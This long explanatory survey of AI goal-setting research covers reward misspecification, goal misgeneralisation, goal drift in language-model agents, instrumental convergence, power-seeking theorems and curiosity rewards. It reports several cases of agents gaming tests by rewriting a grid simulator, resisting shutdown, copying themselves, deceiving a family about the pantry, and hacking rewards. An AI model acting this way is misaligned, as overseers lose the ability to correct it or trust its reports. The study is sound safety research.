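D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between probabilities. Here it grows as an arbitrary objective becomes less likely to lead to something good. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. Dividing by p matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each good outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the objective has to identify about a million of them as backups.

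Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective would achieve about 0.001, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits, and the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that a safe objective is out of reach therefore depends on good outcomes being extremely rare, which they argue informally.

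The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the world, and the agent then finds the best possible policy for it. The basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. But people value similar outcomes similarly, and a family that likes a full pantry will still like it if the rice is a different brand. A second theorem assumes that the objective generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that p may be just as small even then. But a capable robot could nearly always reach some outcome in a group as broad as "the pantry is full and nobody has come to harm". If people valued everything in that group equally, p would be close to 1 and most of the difficulty would disappear. The main open question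 about the theorem is therefore how well a learned objective generalises.

The result does explain why competence can be more dangerous than incompetence. In another of their examples, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable one could reduce the number of outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and rewrite the simulator so that the tests still passed. The grid would be at serious risk of a blackout. Engineers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but they can't list every such trick in advance.

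Marklund and colleagues also proved a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how little information the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and limit on optimisation lets the agent do better than the uninformed baseline. The limit keeps the agent's policy close to the best uninformed policies, and the theorem holds only if some of those are better than others. The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and limit exist, so methods that limit how hard an agent optimises still need a way to find them.

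### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Skilled researchers have also published objectives with much simpler mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, and studied ten of them in depth. Knox and colleagues checked the reward functions as written, without training any agents, and found flaws in nearly all of them.

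For nine of the ten papers, the total reward could be calculated both for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total.

A second test measures how much risk a reward function accepts. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, a crash earns −90 and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked then have equal value when the chance of success, p, satisfies:

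10p − 90(1 − p) = 0

The solution is p = 0.9, so a car that crashes on one trip in ten would be acceptable under this reward function. Knox and colleagues converted each result to a distance per crash and compared it with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

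These figures are not accident rates. The papers studied learning methods, one was about a racing video game, and the calculation ignored the discounting that nearly all of them used in training. Lenient penalties can also be useful, because a car that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty for a crash is too large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves, so that the final objective is still the one people want.

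In 13 of the 19 papers, designers also rewarded particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. This is the same mistake as rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces. Knox and colleagues examined eight of these papers closely and found no description of separating these added rewards and penalties from the true objective, and no guarantee that they would leave the best policy unchanged.

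Trial and error probably hid many of the flaws. All eight research teams that described their design process had written a reward, watched what the car learned and adjusted the reward until they liked the result. This removes faults that show up in test runs, but gives little evidence of what the car will do in other traffic or after longer training. Knox and colleagues offer eight sanity checks that designers can apply beforehand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no automatic tool for validating a driving reward, and judged some of the eight checks impractical to do by hand. One of them is to check whether the reward encourages unwanted behaviour, which nobody can verify by inspection for every road situation.

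### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent trained on a flawless reward may still not learn the intended goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training, then competently pursues it in new situations where the two differ. Unlike in specification gaming, the agent then scores badly even on the written reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else is worth any. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles,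 but it usually ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

The agent often picks up the coin anyway, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The 3.63 percentage point difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive. A success rate therefore means little here unless we know how often an agent with the wrong goal would succeed by accident.

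More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and increasing that share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then found them anywhere in a level. These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew which two features they had to separate. If they had not thought of moving the coin, they would not have discovered the problem even with 100,000 levels.

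The designers had rewarded the coin, but the critic had learned to value the end wall and the policy had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues fed the critic 950 images from various points in the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no significant difference. They then let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

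This complicates any plan to learn an agent's goals by inspecting its critic. In CoinRun, the critic only helped train the policy, which then chose actions without it. In a planner such as LeCun's, the critic's errors would affect behaviour more directly.

### A sub-goal that outlives its use

A sub-goal can replace the goal it was meant to serve. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent explored mazes that contained keys and chests. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each opening used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key led to a reward.

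The researchers then reversed the proportions. With six keys and three chests, three keys are useless, and collecting them delays the reward. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying, and left the remaining chests shut.

The agent had come to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, like a kitchen robot that keeps going to the shop even though groceries are delivered every morning. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned this goal because keys turn up more often than opened chests and so guide it more often. They compare this to evolution, which produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

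### Goal drift in language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually get their goals as written instructions. Their goals can also change through goal drift, a gradual departure from those instructions during a long task. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) measured this drift in a simulated stock market. It counted both drift through action, such as buying shares that serve a competing goal, and drift through inaction, such as failing to sell shares bought for a temporary goal.

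Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran a similar simulation with newer models. In the main version, an agent manages a fund with instructions to maximise profit, while stakeholders send messages pressing it to reduce emissions. No share serves both aims. If the agent has invested its whole budget, its drift score is the fraction of the money in the wrong shares, from 0 (perfect adherence) to 1 (complete drift).

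Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest in the test, stayed at or very near zero drift. Menon and colleagues then had the other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, with its actions still in their context. Several models that had resisted the pressure continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

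Another test gave the agent a temporary sub-goal. It had to minimise emissions until it passed a certain threshold, then switch to profit without a reminder. The newer models consistently identified when to switch, but several failed to switch completely, especially when they took over from GPT-4o-mini. They put new money into profitable shares but kept the environmental shares they already held. In the longest version, with 32 steps for the temporary sub-goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift score to zero within ten steps of taking over.

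This resembles the keys and chests example, but the cause is different. The models were not trained during the simulation, so the text of earlier steps must have influenced them. Unclear instructions may also have caused some of the drift. GPT-5-mini did noticeably worse when Menon and colleagues left out an explicit requirement to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. They ran each stock-market experiment with only ten random seeds. Preliminary results from a simulated emergency room also suggest that inherited drift depends heavily on the setting. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Still, the experiments show that an agent can resist direct pressure and yet follow a bad example in its own history.

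Menon and colleagues add that an agent that never drifted would also be risky, because it could hold on to a harmful goal as firmly as a good one.

### Training for too long or stopping too soon

If an agent keeps learning after release, its designers have to decide how long its goals should keep changing. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, considers a future agent that learns roughly as the brain does. One learning process improves its world model. Another adjusts its critic to predict the reward more accurately, which shapes what the agent wants. Byrnes argues that designers face trouble whether they let this second process run or stop it.

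Suppose the kitchen robot's reward comes from a camera that mistakes a photograph of rice for real rice. Early in training, the robot has received rewards only after filling the shelf with food, so its critic assigns high value to food. If training continues for long enough, the robot may leave a printed advertisement in front of the camera and receive a reward. The critic adjusts, and the robot starts planning to show the camera photographs. The critic now predicts the reward better than before, but the family has no food. In Byrnes's own example, an agent rewarded for human approval learns to get it by kidnapping people's families. He thinks learning algorithms push steadily towards such errors.

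Designers could stop adjusting the critic before the robot discovers the photograph. The robot would still learn facts about the world, but its motives would stay as they were, and they would depend on what it happened to experience before the cut-off. Two robots with the same code and the same reward might end up valuing different things. One might value a full shelf because that had reliably come before a reward in its home, and the other might value the arrival of the delivery van for the same reason.

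Byrnes thinks the usual remedies for overfitting do not solve the problem either. They help when a model has fitted random noise in its training data too closely. Here the reward is wrong, so a critic that generalises perfectly will reproduce the error everywhere. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels worked because the reward for the coin was correct. If the reward has faults, more varied training can correct a mistaken motive, but it also gives the agent more chances to find the faults.

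In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that such an agent uses its critic to judge a new plan and receives the reward only after acting. For most plans, the critic can learn from the result and do better next time. But if the plan is for the agent to copy itself out of the laboratory or rewrite its own reward function, the correction comes too late.

An agent might also decide when its motives should stop changing. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become people who crave it. In Byrnes's terms, the drug would produce a high reward in the brain, but the critic assigns a low value to the plan of taking it, so the person never has the experience that would change the critic. In a robot, this kind of foresight would protect good motives from a faulty reward, but it would also protect bad motives from correction.

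Byrnes would prefer to pause only some updates, in some situations, and he thinks human compassion works partly this way. He offers no general solution, and his argument concerns a type of agent that nobody has built. Pausing updates also leaves the agent to decide how its old motives apply to new things. For example, suppose a robot learned to value a full pantry before its family switched to ready meals. It would have to work out whether a full freezer counts, and it could no longer learn the answer from its reward because its critic would have stopped updating.

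## Sub-goals that planning produces for many different objectives

Even with a faultless cost function and critic, an agent would still have to choose its own sub-goals. Some of these depend little on what the cost function rewards, because a few conditions help with almost any task. For example, a robot has to be switched on to stock a pantry or water a garden.

### Working back from an outcome

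LeCun's planner starts from possible actions and predicts where they lead. A planner can also work backward from the outcome, finding what must be true just before it. If the outcome is rice in the pantry by Friday, the robot must first be in the kitchen with a bag of rice. Before that, it must have bought the rice, which requires an open shop, money and enough charge for the trip. Each condition that doesn't hold yet becomes a sub-goal, and the planner keeps working backward until a single action can bring about whatever is still missing.

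If the outcome is a watered garden instead, the top of the chain changes and a hose replaces the rice. The lower steps still require a charged battery, a working arm and an unlocked door. Every step in both chains also requires the robot to be on. If someone might switch it off on Thursday, "still running on Friday" is a condition that may fail, so the planner adds it as a sub-goal. The planner derives self-preservation in the same way as it derived the shop's opening hours, without anyone writing it into the cost function. LeCun's forward search can also favor plans that keep the robot on, because plans in which it is off on Friday lead to predicted states with an empty pantry.

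The article *Instrumental convergence* describes an instrumental strategy as a policy that an agent selects because it expects the policy to bring about a later state. Very different goals can lead to very similar strategies, especially in more capable agents. For example, two powerful chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, which each have their own quirks.

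### The goals that Omohundro and Bostrom expected

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot that only plays chess. The robot would try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It would also protect its utility function, the formula that ranks outcomes by desirability, because a change to the formula would probably lead it to play less chess. It would seek more space, time, energy and matter to help it play, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

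Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that achieving certain sub-goals raises the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. If both theses are true, people could predict some of an agent's sub-goals while knowing almost nothing about its final goal, though they could not predict its particular actions.

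Bostrom qualified nearly every item. An agent has reason to preserve itself only if its goal extends into the future, and a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. The argument that an agent will try to keep its goals applies only to final goals, since a good planner changes its sub-goals as it learns. An agent may gain by changing a final goal, for example if others will only make deals with an agent that values keeping promises for its own sake. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) adds that a system able to reflect on its aims might change them, a possibility that arguments about AI risk have mostly neglected.

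Gathering resources is worthwhile only while it yields more than it uses up. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence would use up very little in gathering them if it had no rivals and could launch self-copying space probes. He also says that agents without such technology, or among competitors of similar strength, may often find that gathering more isn't worthwhile. The kitchen robot is clearly one of these agents.

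A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to make success more certain, like the robot that overstocks the pantry. It could keep checking the count, gaining less each time, and would continue as long as checking had no downside and no other action had a higher expected value.

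### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to replace this informal reasoning with proof. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

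Here R is a reward function and V\* is the return the best policy for R earns from state s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front scales the sum back to the size of a single reward, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

In a small example, the kitchen robot has two possible moves. One leads to state A, in which it is off for good. The other leads to a second choice, between states B, C and D, and the robot stays in the one it picks. It collects the reward of its final state on every later step. Suppose the four states' rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

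The robot's power is 1/2 at A, the average of one such number, and 3/4 at the second fork, the average of the largest of three such numbers. The second move gives the robot more power. It is also usually the better move, because each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one lies beyond the second move three times in four.

That last result doesn't depend on the rewards being uniform. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. A gets the 10 in six of these, and another state gets it in the other 18. Swapping A's reward with B's turns each assignment that makes A the best into one that makes B the best, and the same works for C and D.

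Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this symmetry argument. Their main theorem applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Roughly, suppose that the long-run behaviours available in one direction include a copy of those available in another, with only the names of the states changed. Then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first direction as favour the second. The theorem covers many environments in which the agent can be shut down, because an agent that is off has only one long-run behaviour, while a running agent usually has many. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour dodging the ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

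However, the move that gives an agent more power is not always the better one. In another example from the same paper, one move leads to a position with three end states in reach, and the other leads more directly to two of the same three. The first position has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but the second move is best for two-thirds of objectives. Similarly, a master key would let the kitchen robot into every flat in the building, but fetching it wastes time if the robot only needs the pantry.

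### What the count leaves out

The theorem counts reward functions, so using it to make a forecast requires assuming that designers and training are about equally likely to produce each rearrangement. Turner and colleagues point out that they are not, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

A different distribution can reverse the result. If the rewards for B, C and D range only from 0 to 0.5, while A's still ranges from 0 to 1, A is the best end state five times in eight. If the designer rewards only being off, A is always the best, and by the formula above it also has the most power. Swapping the rewards would still produce reward functions that favour staying on, but nobody has to use those functions.

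The theorem also assumes that the agent behaves optimally, which trained agents rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops this assumption. Its result requires only that the agent's decision-making be retargetable, meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one kind of outcome to another. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the agent can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, an agent that picks the most valuable one dies under two of the six orders and survives under four. More generally, if each setting that leads to death has n distinct variants that lead to survival, then at least n times as many settings favour survival as favour death.

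Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, meaning that changing the reward can more easily redirect the agent, and so to produce agents that seek power under most reward functions. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an early deep-learning agent called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can send it anywhere else. A better explorer can reach both a key in the first room and a sword some rooms away. It goes for whichever has the higher reward, so swapping the two rewards changes whether it stays or leaves.

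The bias towards survival appears when the designer can redirect the agent's final outcomes by changing its settings, and this ability also makes an agent useful. If changing the settings redirects only the agent's next move, and four of the five possible first moves in the game are fatal, most settings will kill the agent. Like the original theorem, the extension counts settings but doesn't show which ones people will choose.

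Turner later criticised this work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he described both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" and said he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems. He mainly criticised another counting argument, which supposedly shows that training will probably produce systems that secretly scheme against their developers, because more possible goals fit a schemer than an honest system. Drawing on work by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, he compared it to an argument that neural networks can never generalise. Vastly more functions match the training examples but fail on new ones than succeed on both, yet a network trained on some four-digit sums can solve others. Training heavily favours some functions, so counting them all predicts very little. He also argued that reward in current methods mainly controls how strongly each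 example changes the network, which does not guarantee that the network will pursue reward.

These objections don't invalidate the mathematics, but they remove most of its value for predicting what training will produce. They apply much less to an agent that plans. Turner explicitly set aside systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents, and he remained worried about people giving such systems large projects. When a commenter described very long training on real outcomes, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea. The kitchen robot has one cost function, so an engineer can work out, without counting reward functions, whether staying switched on would lower that cost.

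### Whether a useful thing is worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates: that things like resources and technology would be useful to have, and that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people reach their goals, but most people sensibly don't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or invent technology, since that would only delay the milk.

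The second move at the fork is the better one much less often if it carries a penalty. If it lowers the robot's reward by 0.25, perhaps because the robot has to find a hidden charger first, it is better only about half the time. With a penalty of 0.5, it is better only about a quarter of the time.

Gallow also examined the case where an agent's desires are random. In a single choice between two options, neither is more likely to be the rational one. With three or more options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent in one illustration. When one choice leads to another, Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's desires and having more choices later, which fits the fork. But the analysis supports no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence or more resources. A highly disruptive agent might leave less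 to chance by ending its own existence, because the world would be more predictable without it.

Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues partly about what an agent can care about. In the fork example, only the end state counts in the long run. Gallow also lets the agent care about how it gets there, so an agent that loves calculating digits of pi might not want to take time off to seize more computers. Gallow's model seems better for an agent with unknown desires. The distinction makes less difference for a planner whose engineers penalized only an empty pantry, because its cost function has no term for how the food arrived.

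*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that agents have several goals and are not always willing to pursue one at the expense of all the others. Predicting that an agent would disempower humanity therefore requires showing that it would accept everything else this involves in exchange for the power. This is reassuring if the agent's other goals include people's welfare, but not if the agent is a robot with a single goal, since it has no other goals to sacrifice.

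Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited form of the original claim. He compares the sets of results, including gambles, that an agent could bring about after each option. If one option makes available everything that the other does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. Survival usually meets this condition, because a running robot could do nothing and get much the same result as if it were off. If an option widens what the agent can achieve in every direction, as extra money or energy might, an agent with any preferences at all will almost certainly choose it and will accept some small risk to get it, though a large enough drawback can outweigh this incentive.

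Most real options open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will choose. Which of two options gives a robot more power can depend on what the robot wants. Suppose a robot will get one of four dishes. The first option lets it rule out any one dish, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one dish to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If the robot dislikes only one dish, the first option is better, because the robot is certain to avoid that dish instead of avoiding it five times in six. If it likes only one dish, the second is better, because it gets that dish half the time instead of one time in three.

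The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It helps with nearly every goal, so Tarsney thinks convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of getting it. Convergence is much less useful for predicting the behavior of agents that face many strong rivals, where a bid for power is risky and rules out a quiet life. He does not claim that real agents will have random goals, and he allows that they might be averse to power.

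### Which agents have these incentives

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) attributes incentives to seek power to strategic and intelligent agents "engaging in suitable types of planning". For planning to give an agent an incentive to stay switched on, the agent must at least choose actions by their predicted results and have a world model that includes the off switch and ways to affect it. The agent must also have more to gain after the moment when someone might press the switch than it would lose by preventing the press.

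A thermostat fails these tests. The robot that only minimises its distance to a shelf fails them once it arrives, because the distance stays at zero whether the robot is on or off. It would have a reason to stay on only if it predicted that someone would carry it away. The robot that is penalised for every step the pantry is empty passes them far more easily, since there is always another week's food to buy.

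The planning horizon also matters. Suppose that A in the fork starts giving reward on the next step and B, C and D start one step later, with no reward in between. The second move is then better with probability 0.75γ. That is about two times in three with γ = 0.9 and three times in eight with γ = 0.5, so a short-sighted robot would more often let itself be turned off. For the same reason, it would also fail to stock up before a snowstorm. The goals of agents built on language models can't be read off a cost function, so only tests of behaviour can show how far any of this applies to them.

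Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that instrumental goals are features of advanced AI systems rather than faults, and that people should manage them because technical fixes cannot eliminate them. An AI system, like a bed, gets its purpose from the people who make and use it. Under Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, a given end makes certain means necessary, so a system that pursues its end for a long time in a particular environment will need whatever lets it continue. Fourie adds that similar behaviour can arise by accident when training, user requests and infrastructure interact.

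If a family relies on a kitchen robot for food on Friday, the robot has to be running on Friday. It needs to stay on only because the family relies on it, and designers can sometimes change that. If a neighbour reliably does the shopping whenever the robot is off, the pantry stays full either way and the robot has much less to gain by staying on. Designers can also change the robot's objective, as in the off-switch game, where a robot that is unsure what people want can gain by letting them turn it off.

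Banning a sub-goal by name leaves in place the end it serves and the condition that makes it useful. Omohundro compared such bans to trying to "whack all the moles". If designers gave a system a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build a second system to do the work, or add a new layer of software and change that instead. He thought such bans were hopeless against a powerful system, though three bans can stop a weak robot that knows only three ways to stay on. If the designer of a better planner adds a large penalty for blocking the off switch, the robot could still stay on by keeping out of reach, telling the family that the pantry is nearly empty, or starting a copy of itself on their laptop. The designer could ban each of these too, but the robot's incentive comes from the difference between the total penalties it predicts if it is on and if it is off, and the bans don't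 reduce that difference.

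## Agents that choose their own goals

So far the kitchen robot has worked out its sub-goals from a cost function that somebody wrote. Some agents also generate goals when nobody has given them a task. Researchers call this open-ended learning because the agent keeps producing new goals or skills, with no final task to end the process. A manufacturer might want it because a robot leaves the factory before anyone knows which kitchen it will work in. A few weeks of opening drawers and pouring water could teach the robot skills that its owners would need later. But the designer now writes only a rule for generating goals, and has to predict from that rule what the agent will pursue.

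### Rewards for surprise and for learning

The simplest rule rewards the agent for whatever it fails to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used this version:

curiosity reward = ‖f(x[t], a[t]) − φ(x[t+1])‖²

Here x[t] is what the agent observes, a[t] is its action, φ is an encoder and f is the world model. The reward is the squared error in predicting the encoding of the next observation.

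Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games, and never showed them the score. With one kind of encoder, the agents still outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, every brick the ball knocks out leaves a more complicated pattern, so a curious agent scores points as a by-product. They suggest that game designers place new sights along the path to success. Kitchens aren't designed that way, and a gas tap can be as novel to an agent as a rice jar. Even in a few of the games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

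The agents also learned to stay alive. The researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so dying was an event like any other. The agents avoided it because it sent them back to the start, which they could already predict. Self-preservation, one of the drives Omohundro expected, therefore appeared without any task, though the same reward would have favoured dying if it had led somewhere new.

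Another rule rewards the agent for improving its predictions. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) gives the formula as:

learning-progress reward = log p(s[t] | s[t−1], a[t−1], θ[t]) − log p(s[t] | s[t−1], a[t−1], θ[t−1])

Both terms measure the probability the world model assigns to the state that just occurred, given the previous state and action. θ[t] denotes the model's settings after it has learned from the event, and θ[t−1] denotes its settings before. If the robot gave "spoons in this drawer" a probability of 0.1 before looking and 0.4 afterwards, its reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it watches a coin land heads and still gives heads a probability of 0.5, its reward is zero.

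### The noisy television

The choice of rule matters because an agent rewarded for prediction error can collect reward forever from anything random, such as the coin, since its error never falls. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that keeps watching a screen of static.

Burda and colleagues placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 for reaching the far end. The agent never found the goal in any trial without curiosity, but typically learned to reach it every time when curiosity was added. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after a long time. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes television-watching as reward hacking because it maximises the combined reward without teaching the agent anything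 useful.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the noisy-TV problem and its first remedy, rewarding reductions in error, to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared this remedy with rewarding raw error on a grid of 900 cells, half of them predictable and half showing a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the world model of an agent rewarded for raw error had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells, no better than the 7.07 that a perfect model would average on the random ones. An agent rewarded for reducing its error reached 2.94 on the predictable cells.

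This robustness can reduce exploration in environments without noise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured learning progress by comparing the world model's current error with a second network's prediction of the error of the model's previous version. They tested this in a simulation of a car in a valley, counting how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each agent visited. An agent with a curiosity reward like Burda's visited 91% of them without noise, but only 13% when one of its actions produced random observations. The learning-progress agent visited 77% without noise and 67% with it. Of the seven methods tested, it ranked fifth without noise and first with it.

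Learning progress is also hard to compute for some systems, because the agent has to check its updated model against events it has already seen. Language models can learn in context, which means they adapt to the text in front of them without changing their internal settings. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* shows that the prediction errors of an in-context learner cannot provide this check in general. Roboticists are still working on such rewards. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) computes a robot's curiosity from the errors of its vision and world models.

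### When the bonus outweighs the task

For an agent that also has a task, Hou and colleagues write the weighted sum of the two rewards as:

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward

The weight β sets how much curiosity reward counts relative to task reward. Suppose a day of housework earns the kitchen robot a task reward of 1 and no curiosity reward, while a day in front of a noisy television earns it a curiosity reward of 5, from prediction error, and no task reward. The television gives the higher total reward whenever 5β is greater than 1, so at any β above 0.2 the robot permanently stops doing housework.

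Suppose the designer rewards learning progress instead, so the television earns the robot nothing. Exploring the rest of the building teaches it half as much each day as the day before, so it earns 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. With β at 0.5, these add 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63 to its total reward. The robot explores for two days, neglecting the pantry, and then goes back to work. With β at 0.1, it never explores and may never discover the cheaper shop round the corner.

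The robot stops neglecting its work after two days only because there is nothing left to learn in the building. If it can read the internet, it might go on making progress worth 5 a day for years, and learnable material would keep it from its work just as static would. A learning-progress reward also doesn't account for who owns the cupboards the robot opens. This gap matters for proposals to make curiosity a powerful agent's final goal.

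The designer can choose a safe β here because she knows all the numbers in advance. Burda and colleagues gave the task a weight of 1 and curiosity a weight of 0.01 in five games with rare rewards, without any tuning. Scores improved in four games, but the researchers left the best way of combining the two to future work. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead keep the two apart. One network learns to seek out errors and controls the agent during training, while another learns only the task and takes over afterwards. This works for a robot that stops learning on delivery day, but one that keeps learning in the home still has to divide its time between curiosity and the task.

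### Setting a goal, practising it and keeping the skill

Curiosity rewards are given for single moments, but an agent can also set its own goals. It picks a state, such as "the jar is open", and practises reaching it with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving itself a reward of 1 when it succeeds and 0 otherwise. Once it succeeds reliably, it stores the skill and records how good it has become, then uses that record to pick the next goal. Many designs favour goals with high competence progress, meaning those at which the agent is currently improving, because goals that are too easy or too hard teach it little. Stored skills also make new goals achievable. For example, a robot that can open jars can start learning to measure out rice.

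*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) describes several systems of this type. Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, uses a language model to propose tasks of suitable difficulty. The model writes a program for each task, revises it until it works, and adds it to a library for use in later programs. The language model itself does not change. Another agent, AdA, trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, prioritizing those it could learn most from. After about a month it showed little that was new, because both the tasks and its network were limited.

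The psychologist Samuel Gershman proposes a way for an agent to score its own objectives. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, starts from the observation that an agent free to choose goals by their value would keep choosing the nearest easy one. He suggests scoring a goal g by the surprise it should bring:

U(g) = V(g) − V̂(g)

V(g) is the return the agent would really get by pursuing the goal, and V̂(g) is what it currently expects. The kitchen robot might face these four goals:

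| Goal | Real return V | Expected return V̂ | Score U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a jar | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Close a drawer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Juggle eggs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slice bread | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.50 |

The robot practises on the jar. As it improves, its expectation catches up with its results, the score falls to zero and it moves on. The robot can't keep its score up by rating every state highly, because it would then expect high returns too and every score would drop to zero. It could prolong the surprises by slowing its own learning, but Gershman argues that this would also lower its returns. The formula counts only results that are better than expected, so it gives the robot no reason to drop plates to see how they break, whereas a reward for any error might.

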